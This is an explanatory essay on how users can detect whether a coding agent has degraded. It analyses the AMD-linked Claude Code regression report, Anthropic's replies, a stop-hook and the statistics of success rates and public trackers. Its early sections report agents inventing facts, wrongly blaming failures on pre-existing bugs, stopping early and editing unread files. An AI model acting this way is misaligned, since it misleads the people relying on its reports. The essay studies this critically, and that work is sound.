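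The best-known attempt to prove from a user's own logs that an agent had gotten worse began on April 2, 2026, as issue 42796 in Claude Code's public issue tracker. Its title described the product as unusable for complex engineering tasks. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that a LinkedIn post linked the account that filed the issue to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD.

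The data came from Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo on IREE, an open-source compiler for AI programs. Claude Opus 4.6 analyzed the logs and wrote the text, which Vanik published as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The analysis covers 6,852 session files from four projects between January 30 and April 1, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning, but most of Vanik's January logs were already gone.

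Agents wrote low-level code, often for more than 30 minutes without supervision. They had to follow a rules file of over 5,000 words. In one weekend in February, they wrote 191,000 lines of code that the team merged into the project. The table shows how the agents' behavior changed after that.

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
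| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The agents also rewrote whole files more often and started using abbreviated variable names that the rules file banned. After March 23, interruptions rose again, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls.

Several readers distrusted the analysis because the model under suspicion wrote it. Its main figures are consistent with each other. The published percentages imply about 222,000 tool calls up to March 23, which leaves a plausible 13,000 for the last nine days. The closing note, in which Claude asks for its ability to think to be restored, is much weaker evidence, because Claude was reading logs and could not observe how much it used to reason.

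Reading before editing is sensible, but 6.6 reads per edit is not a general standard. Rhizome Lab's session had 644 reads and 990 edits, or 0.65 reads per edit, far below the ratio in Vanik's worst period. The ratio depends on the kind of work, and the count leaves out any files the agent reads through shell commands. The ratio is more informative for tracking changes within the same work.

"Not recently read" is also weaker than "never read", because the agent may have opened the file earlier in a long session. Rhizome Lab's log includes "File not read yet" errors, which suggests that Claude Code already rejects some edits to files the agent has never opened.

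### Estimating hidden reasoning

Vanik wanted to know whether the agents were reasoning less, but the reasoning began to disappear from the transcripts on March 5 and was gone from all of them by March 12. Each reasoning block still carried a signature, a coded string. In 7,146 blocks that had both the reasoning and a signature, their lengths were closely correlated (0.971), so Vanik could estimate the length of missing reasoning from its signature.

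| Period | Estimated median length of a block |
|---|---|
| January 30–February 8 | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 |
| March 1–5 | 560 |
| From March 12 | 600 |

The estimate is clever, but it measures the length of a reasoning block, not how much the agent reasoned about a task. Suppose an agent used to write one block of 2,200 characters before starting work, and now writes four blocks of 700 characters between its tool calls. The median block length falls by 68%, even though the total rises to 2,800 characters. The median would also leave out turns with no reasoning. Dividing the total estimated reasoning by the number of tasks or tool calls would have avoided both problems.

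The blocks used to link signatures to reasoning all came from before Anthropic hid the reasoning text. If Anthropic changed the signature format at the same time, the later estimates would be wrong. The drop by late February doesn't depend on the format staying the same, because the reasoning was still visible then.

### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, answered on April 6 and posted the reply on Hacker News as bcherny. Cherny wrote that the reasoning was still taking place and that a display change had only hidden it. Claude Code responded faster because it no longer needed to prepare summaries of the reasoning for the screen, but users could turn the summaries back on. Cherny also warned that a model analyzing the stored transcripts might mistake hidden reasoning for absent reasoning.

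Vanik's estimates support Cherny on this point. Reasoning blocks were about as long after March 12 as in the first days of March, so hiding the reasoning doesn't seem to have shortened it. But the warning doesn't explain the drop in February, when the text could still be measured.

Cherny pointed to two new defaults to explain this. On February 9, with the release of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn instead of using a fixed budget. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium. Cherny explained how to reverse both changes and closed the issue.

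Several users objected that they had been using high effort all along, and one of them sent Cherny the identifiers of five conversations. Cherny read the conversations and confirmed that every request had used high effort. Cherny also found that the agent had not reasoned at all on the turns where it invented facts, including a version number for the payment service Stripe and part of a commit's identifier, while it had been right on turns with long reasoning. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off while Anthropic investigated.

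Five conversations from one user can't show how common this was, and the suggested remedy, switching off adaptive thinking, had mixed results. One person in the discussion reported a huge improvement. The user who had sent the conversations tried it and soon reported more bad results. Another user, on Hacker News, found that Claude worked as well as it had before March but used up the subscription's allowance 40% faster.

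The report's author wrote on Hacker News that neither default explained the decline, because the sessions had run at maximum effort with adaptive thinking off. According to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026), Laurenzo also wrote that no combination of effort settings had changed the agents' tendency to take the easiest path. If these settings had applied throughout, neither default could have caused the decline. But the report doesn't list the settings for each session or give the date they changed, so the shop's record has a line for them.

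### Why the hook recorded zero

The most widely repeated figure comes from a hook that Vanik wrote to stop agents from giving up early. Whenever an agent tried to end its turn, the hook searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "not caused by my changes", "good stopping point" and "should I continue". If it found one, it told the agent to keep working. According to the report, the hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before then.

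The hook probably didn't exist for most of the period in which it recorded nothing. The report doesn't say when it was installed, but describes it as a response to the decline that was unnecessary in the good period. Vanik also added each phrase after an agent had used it. If the hook had been running all along, the zero would be impressive. Between March 8 and 23, it fired about 1.5 times per 1,000 tool calls, and at that rate it would have fired about 25 times in the roughly 16,000 tool calls between January 30 and February 12.

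The report's other figures also show that the behavior wasn't new. Vanik had to correct agents six times before March 8 and 13 times afterwards for refusing responsibility for a failure. Vanik could have made a fair comparison by searching the surviving older transcripts for the same phrases.

Even the total is uncertain, since the daily counts add up to 176 and the category counts to 149. The difference is small next to the supposed rise from zero, but it suggests that nobody checked the machine-written text against the log.

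The hook also treats "existing bug" and "before my changes" as violations, whether or not they are true. This assumes that every test passed before the agent started, which may have been true of Vanik's projects. But a commenter with other projects found that Claude had correctly identified several older faults. Phrases such as "next session" and "getting long" can also appear in a good message. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's account of the affair, credits the hook with "zero false positives" but includes no check of this claim.

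The hook also affects what it measures. It lets the agent stop on the second attempt, whatever the agent's message contains, so it never counts two excuses in a row. It bans most questions about whether to continue, which may make agents guess more.

### Costs, busy hours and one word

According to the report, Claude Code also sent 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February, although Vanik typed about the same number of prompts. At list prices, the bill would have risen from $345 to $42,121. Part of the increase was deliberate, because Vanik went from running at most three agents at a time to ten or more. The report attributes most of the rest to failed attempts and corrections.

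But the February figure of 1,498 requests can't be right, because there were 5,608 prompts and every prompt an agent answers needs at least one request. The report says only that January's data is incomplete, but February's must be too. The true increase could be far smaller, so we can't tell from these figures how much the errors cost.

A finding about busy hours also depends on very little data. After Anthropic hid the reasoning, the longest hourly median signature was 8.8 times as long as the shortest, up from 2.6 times. The report takes this as a sign that Anthropic rationed reasoning when demand was high. But the longest median, at 1 a.m., comes from only 13 blocks. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the ratio is again about 2.6.

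Retellings often dropped or changed such details. *Thinking Depth Regression* reports a 642% increase in the model's use of the word "simplest" as a sign that it was choosing easy fixes. In the original, that figure describes Vanik's typed use of the word, which rose from about 4 uses to 19. The model's use rose 74%, from 2.7 to 4.7 per 1,000 tool calls.

### What Anthropic's report explains

On April 23, Anthropic confirmed three faults: the lower default effort set on March 4, the bug introduced on March 26 that deleted earlier reasoning, and the length limit added on April 16. Vanik's data ends on April 1, so only the effort setting and the bug could have affected it.

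| Finding | How far Anthropic's explanations go |
|---|---|
| Reasoning missing from transcripts | Explained by Cherny as a change to the display |
| Further decline in early March | Explained by lower effort only if the sessions used the default |
| Interruptions nearly doubled after March 23 | Partly explained if the bug affected these sessions |
| Fewer reads per edit from mid-February | Not explained by the three faults |
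| Shorter reasoning blocks by late February | Not explained by the three faults; may reflect adaptive thinking |
| Decline at maximum effort | Not explained by the lower default |
| Hook fired only after March 8 | Open: it was probably not running earlier |
| 80 times as many requests | Open: more agents, missing February data |
| Greater variation by hour | Open: depends on 13 blocks |

The unexplained changes in February are the most interesting. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort level.

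A new model may explain much of this. By Cherny's dates, Opus 4.6 arrived on February 9, so ten of the fourteen days in Vanik's good period came before it, as did the whole baseline for reasoning length. Most of the 6.6 reads per edit in the good period therefore probably came from an older model, though the report has Claude Opus 4.6 describe the fall to 2.0 as its own. The new model may have read less, or reasoned in shorter blocks, without any hidden limit.

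The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because the largest fall in the ratio came even earlier, from 21.8 in the first, partial week of data to 6.3 in the next, both within the good period. The work itself was probably changing. One commenter suggested that dozens of agents had added code faster than people could review it, leaving a project too tangled for any agent to maintain.

Vanik could have told some of these explanations apart by rerunning a few tasks from early February, on the files as they were then, with the old and new models at the same effort. If the older model still read more before editing, the new model would be the more likely cause. If both read little, the cause would more likely be the harness or the servers behind it.

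The report gives good evidence that the agents behaved differently and that supervising them became harder. It doesn't establish Vanik's explanation, that Anthropic quietly limited Claude's reasoning for subscribers and then hid the evidence. AMD kept using the product after the complaint. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AMD would embed Claude across its software development and engineering teams, as part of a partnership in which Anthropic will use AMD's chips.

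### Other ways to keep a record

Most users don't have thousands of sessions to analyze. A diary is easier to keep and can include things a session log doesn't, such as what the user expected and how long the repair took. Meiklejohn's record of failures in the live-music app is a good example because it connects each error with the guardrail that followed. It leaves out the sessions that went well and the errors Meiklejohn never noticed.

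People who keep a diary usually end up sorting its entries into categories. Vanik's hook has five, and about half of its categorized firings (73 of 149) were for messages that tried to blame a failure on something else. The script checks for blame first and stops at the first matching phrase, so a message that both blames an older bug and asks whether to continue counts only as blame. Categories based on one person's past irritations may suit that person's project well, but counts based on them are poor statistics about agents in general.

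Systematically labeling errors in transcripts is slower but more reliable. The user defines each type of error, applies the definitions to every session from a chosen period, including those that went well, and has someone else label a sample independently. Disagreements show which definitions are too vague. Even Tang and colleagues' experts often disagreed about causes at first, so a user working alone is likely to be inconsistent too.

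Checking labels against a separate record also helps. Anthropic had a model classify Claude Code sessions by purpose, then compared the results with automatic logs of code changes. More than 90% of the sessions the model labeled as creating or modifying code contained such changes. A user could similarly check every session labeled "tests passed" for a test command that ran after the last edit.

Counting failed tool calls takes even less effort, but it mostly measures execution errors. In Rhizome Lab's session, 93% of tool calls succeeded, and shell commands caused 234 of the 257 errors. Such a count misses a command that runs successfully but deletes the wrong file, and it may include a test run that correctly reveals a bug.

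Claude Code's /insights command also summarizes a user's sessions. One user's published report, *Claude Code Insights*, groups requests by purpose, with 71 bug fixes and 63 responses to code reviews, and counts how often each tool was used. Such a report can reveal habits the user had not noticed, but it can't show why a session ended. A user who spots a wrong turn and quickly starts over may look the same in the data as one who gives up.

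Some people count their own reactions instead. A commenter on Hacker News found that their messages to Claude over the previous week contained 2.1 times as many swear words per message as those from the three weeks before. The commenter rightly concluded that either the model or their own patience had degraded.

Public collections of AI incidents, like Yan's 30 reconstructed cases, record serious failures such as deleted databases, often in enough detail to show which safeguard was missing. They contain few of the small errors that take up most users' time. They also depend on someone being willing to publish an embarrassing story, and they don't record how many similar tasks went well.

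### What sharing a transcript reveals

Other people can check a user's conclusions only if they can see the evidence, but a transcript may contain almost everything the agent read. In the web shop, that could include customers' addresses, unreleased prices, and a password from a command's output.

Claude Code's /bug command sends a conversation to Anthropic. Cherny told users that the company then sees only the conversation, not the rest of their code. As one user pointed out, the conversation includes any file the agent has opened, so a long session may reveal much of a project.

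Users can remove names and passwords before they share a transcript, but a search for known patterns will miss some secrets. Removing too much can also destroy the evidence. If the shop's owner deletes the name of the edited file, nobody else can tell that the agent broke the rule about the basket page.

Many people therefore share only their conclusions. After Laurenzo's complaint, one Hacker News commenter wrote a small program that searches transcripts for the phrases in Vanik's hook. The commenter ran it on 80 sessions and called the result interesting, but declined to give details. Others can still run the program on their own computers and publish only the totals, but a total can't show whether "existing bug" was an excuse or an accurate diagnosis.

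Large public collections avoid some of this difficulty because their contributors have agreed to share. SyFI's *TraceLab* contains 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 52 users, with 743,819 tool calls. It records tool use, delays and the amount of text processed, so users can compare their own logs with it. Its contributors are unlikely to be typical, because people who work with medical records or a client's confidential code can rarely share their sessions.

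The safest way to share evidence of a single error is often to reproduce it in a project that contains nothing confidential. The shop's owner could create a small copy with invented customers, the same rule about the basket page and the same failing test, then run the agent several times. If the agent edits the page again, the owner can publish the whole transcript. If it doesn't, the error may depend on something the copy leaves out.

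## Telling a real change from chance

A transcript can prove that an agent edited the wrong page, but to show that the agent has gotten worse, a user has to compare two success rates, and both depend partly on luck. An agent with a steady 80% success rate that gets ten tasks a week will fail at four or more of them in about one week out of eight. If 1,000 people use such an agent this way, about 120 of them will have that many failures in a given week, and most of those affected the next week will be different people.

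### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on how often the user is willing to be wrong. With a 5% significance level, a user who compares two periods in which nothing changed will still find a "change" 5% of the time. With 80% power, a user will detect a real decline of the stated size 80% of the time. If the runs are independent, the number needed before the suspected change, and again after it, is

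n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The part in square brackets is the variance of single runs, which is largest when the agent succeeds about half the time. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

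For a fall from 80% to 70%, n is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 runs before the change and 290 after. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 runs each before and after. A developer who gives an agent ten tasks a day would need a month on each side of the change to detect the larger fall and almost ten months to detect the smaller one. The smaller fall is about the size of the 3% drop that Anthropic traced to its length limit, which lasted four days.

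### Running the same tasks again

Some of this variation comes from the tasks. If the tasks after the change happen to be harder, the success rate falls even if the agent is the same. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing results task by task on the same set, which removes much of this variation. The part in square brackets then becomes

ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K

K is the number of runs per task, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances between runs of the same task before and after the change. ω² measures how unevenly the change affects different tasks.

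Suppose an agent always succeeds at 60% of a team's tasks and has a 50% chance on each of the others, for an overall rate of 80%. After an update, its chance on the harder tasks falls to 25%, and the overall rate falls to 70%. The table shows what the team would need to detect this drop.

| Design | Tasks | Runs per task | Runs before (and again after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks before and after | 290 each time | 1 | 290 |
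| Same tasks | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Same tasks | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Same tasks | 26 | 10 | 260 |

Using the same tasks before and after the update cuts the number of runs needed by about half. Repeating a smaller set requires preparing fewer tasks but takes more runs in total, because repetition only averages out the variation between runs of the same task. A small set may also contain too many or too few of the tasks that the update affected, and repetition can't correct that. In this example, the team would need at least 12 tasks, however often it ran them.

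Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent evidence makes a result look more certain than it is. Miller found that allowing for related questions could make the margin of error three times as large. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does these calculations for paired tasks and repeated runs. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. At a lower temperature, a task with a 55% chance of success may always succeed and one with a 45% chance may always fail, so the result depends more on which tasks are in the set.

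### Errors that have not happened yet

Even a perfect record leaves a lot of uncertainty about rare errors. An agent that deletes the wrong file in 1% of sessions still has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent sessions without doing so. A user with 300 clean sessions therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1%. The rule of three puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at about 3/n after n trials without an error, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean sessions.

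The web shop's record listed one forbidden edit in the 11 sessions where the rule about the basket page applied. That is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 41%.

The same arithmetic applies to new rules and hooks. If an error occurs in one session out of 50, a user who adds a rule against it has a 36% chance of seeing no error in the next 50 sessions even if the rule does nothing. Detecting that an error rate has doubled from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 sessions before the change and 2,300 after. For serious but rare errors, a small team will do better to limit the agent's access than to wait for enough data.

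### How users' records mislead

Collecting more sessions doesn't help if something other than the agent has changed, most commonly the mix of tasks. An agent that succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones will succeed at 82% overall when a fifth of the tasks are hard, but only 70% when half are. Comparing results for easy and hard tasks separately, or rerunning a fixed set of tasks, avoids this problem.

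In April 2026, a widely shared claim that a model had got worse failed for this reason. BridgeMind, the team behind the benchmark BridgeBench, posted that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude Opus 4.6, because its accuracy on a test for made-up answers had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The post drew criticism (Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*). According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks included in both tests, the score fell only from about 87% to about 85%, which is well within normal variation for so few tasks.

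The post appeared on April 12, when none of the three faults Anthropic later confirmed in Claude Code was active. Users who complained in March could still be right, but this benchmark didn't support their complaints.

Rising expectations are harder to see in a record. A result that impressed a user in January may annoy them in June, after better models have come out. To check for this, the user can write down what counts as success before each run, and occasionally regrade old results mixed in with new ones, with the dates hidden.

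Complaints can also produce more complaints. After reading that an agent has gotten worse, people look harder for errors and may blame the agent for failures they would otherwise have ignored. This is a weakness of Code Canary, which Benenson (2026) presents in *Introducing*. The tool asks developers after each session whether the agent completed the task, how good the code was and how many corrections they made, then publishes the combined ratings. Benenson calls these ratings the earliest and most reliable signal available. They may well be early, but their reliability is doubtful, because a developer who already suspects a decline has more reason to install the tool and may rate more harshly. A team can reduce the problem by rating every session, or a random sample, and by using checks that don't depend on how anyone feels about the agent. Complaints are still useful for finding faults,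 and Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with helping it fix the April faults.

People often choose what to measure after looking at the data. A user who checks 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change when nothing has changed. Using old data to choose a measure and new data to test it avoids this problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* first tested seven kinds of behavior, then retested the two with the clearest shifts using newly written questions. For one of the two, the difference between the original model and a version trained on harmful advice shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 11 on the new questions. The first estimate was very uncertain, but some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a measure because its first result was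 large.

The date a record starts can also mislead. Someone who starts a diary after an unusually bad week will probably record an improvement the next week, and may credit a new rule or setting for it. Vanik's hook, in the analysis that Laurenzo filed, could not count anything that happened before the hook existed. A user can avoid both problems by leaving out the week that prompted the record and applying the same search to older transcripts.

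A model used as a judge makes its own errors, and these can change if its provider updates it. In the disposition drift study, the judge rescored 600 replies and gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and most of the variation came from the models under test. But a judge can be consistently wrong. To check the judge's labels, an AI assistant labeled 60 replies, and a person labeled only 20 of them. A team should keep the judge's version and instructions fixed, hide which results are new, and have a person label a sample. If the provider withdraws the judge, the team needs to rescore the old results with the new one.

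### Public trackers

Several websites rerun fixed tests on a schedule, which removes most of these problems. MarginLab gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. *Did They Nerf Claude?* has Claude Code answer science questions. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* page reports tests of that model through Anthropic's API, which developers use to connect their own programs to the model.

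| Tracker | Tasks | Runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarginLab | 50 coding tasks | 50 a day | ±13.8 points for a day, ±4.8 for a week, ±2.3 for four weeks |
| *Did They Nerf Claude?* | 50 science questions | 100 a day | About ±10 points per set of 50, at 85% accuracy |
| AI Stupid Level | Seven coding tasks, plus reasoning and tool use | 294 coding attempts a day | ±2.2 points on a combined score out of 100 |

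MarginLab's margins are the smallest changes that would count as significant, but a real fall of exactly that size would be detected only about half the time. AI Stupid Level's margin is narrow partly because it runs a few coding tasks many times, so its results are less informative about other kinds of work. Testing is also expensive, at about $16 a day for Claude Opus 5 alone.

Keeping the tests the same takes constant attention. *Did They Nerf Claude?* removed 27 results from its history. Six had used 200 questions instead of 50, and the other 21 were affected by usage limits or server failures. Otherwise, reaching a subscription's usage limit could have looked like a decline in the model's ability.

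Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Testing for a change every day at the 5% level gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown concludes that Claude Code had declined because its latest daily pass rate was 52%, significantly below a baseline of 65%. But about five of 95 days would cross such a threshold by chance even if nothing had changed, and Brown advises against trusting a single bad day. The pass rate had reportedly been low for about a week, which is better evidence, but Brown gives no combined figure for that week. Brown also sells a service for switching between models, and so benefits financially when one of them declines.

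*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends methods designed for repeated checks, which balance false alarms against the delay before a real change is detected. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes one, the Page-Hinkley test. Each day, the test takes how far the score is below its running average, subtracts a small tolerance, and adds the result to a total. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, but a lasting decline keeps raising the total until it reaches a threshold and sets off an alarm. With scores from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.30, a lasting fall of 0.04 would set off the alarm after about ten days, so a four-day fault of that size would end before the alarm.

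AI Stupid Level's older alarms had no significance test, and the site withdrew 492 of them in September 2026. Its new alarms have been active only since early October. By early December, they had detected no lasting decline in Claude Opus 5.

Trackers have detected few faults that companies later confirmed. The best match is from 2025, when IsItNerfed recorded a decline in Claude Code around the time that Anthropic's routing fault spread on August 29. Educative's *What went wrong with Claude?* dates the routing fix to September 4. In January 2026, after MarginLab's results drew attention, a member of the Claude Code team confirmed a harness fault introduced on January 26 and removed on January 28. That fault lasted only two days, so it can't account for a decline lasting weeks, and MarginLab completed only about 100 runs in that time, which left a margin of error of nearly ten points.

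Such tests could have missed the faults of spring 2026. The faults did not affect the API, so a tracker that used only the API could not have detected them. A tracker that started a new session for each task would have missed the bug that deleted reasoning, which appeared only after an hour's break. Even four days of MarginLab's tests in Claude Code would have had a margin of error of about seven points, too wide to reveal a three-point drop.

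Other methods are much more sensitive but can't show whether a change matters. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested a single token from 189 model services every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities the models gave. It found 37 suspected changes, almost all in models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. A shift in these probabilities could come from a faster server program as easily as from a worse model.

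### A procedure for a small team

A team can run its own tracker on the work it cares about. The figures below are based on the example agent from earlier, which has an 80% success rate and costs $2 per run.

1. **Choose 40 tasks from past work.** Save the starting files, the exact request and an automatic check for each. ezyang (2025) builds a personal benchmark from tasks that a model could not solve on its first attempt. The set should also include tasks the agent usually completes, since a decline can't show up on tasks it already fails. Keep the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data.

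2. **Record the versions and settings.** Note the model version, harness version, reasoning effort, rules file and outside tools for every run. Claude Code changes almost daily, so turn off automatic updates until a round of tests is finished. Use the same harness as in normal work, and include a few tasks that resume after a long break.

3. **Write down the measure and the threshold before the first run.** The main measure could be the share of runs that pass the check without changing any file outside the task. Other measures can suggest what to investigate, but they shouldn't set off the alarm.

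4. **Run every task five times, then do it all again.** Nothing has changed between the two rounds, so the difference between them shows how much the results vary by chance. In the disposition drift study, two samples from the same model typically differed by about three points. Together, the two rounds form the baseline, which costs $800.

5. **Run each task once a week.** This costs $80. If the agent passes at least four fewer tasks than the baseline predicts, for example 28 instead of 32, run a full round of five runs per task. Chance alone will cause this about twice a year. A real fall of ten points will cause it in about half of the weeks.

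6. **Raise the alarm only if the full round is at least six points below the baseline.** Leave out the weekly result that prompted it, because the team reacted to that result for being low. *AgentAssay* (2026) recommends requiring a fall to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Six points meets the first condition for this agent, but the team has to decide whether it meets the second. A full round would confirm a real ten-point fall about nine times out of ten.

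7. **Change one thing at a time to find the cause.** Rerun the tasks with the previous harness version, then with the earlier effort setting or rules file. If the old harness restores the old results with the same model, the update is the likely cause. If nothing the team controls makes a difference, the model or the servers may have changed, and the team can send the company its tasks, versions and transcripts.

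If the full round doesn't confirm a fall, the team should record how large a fall it could have missed. With 40 tasks, a three-point fall could easily go unnoticed for months.
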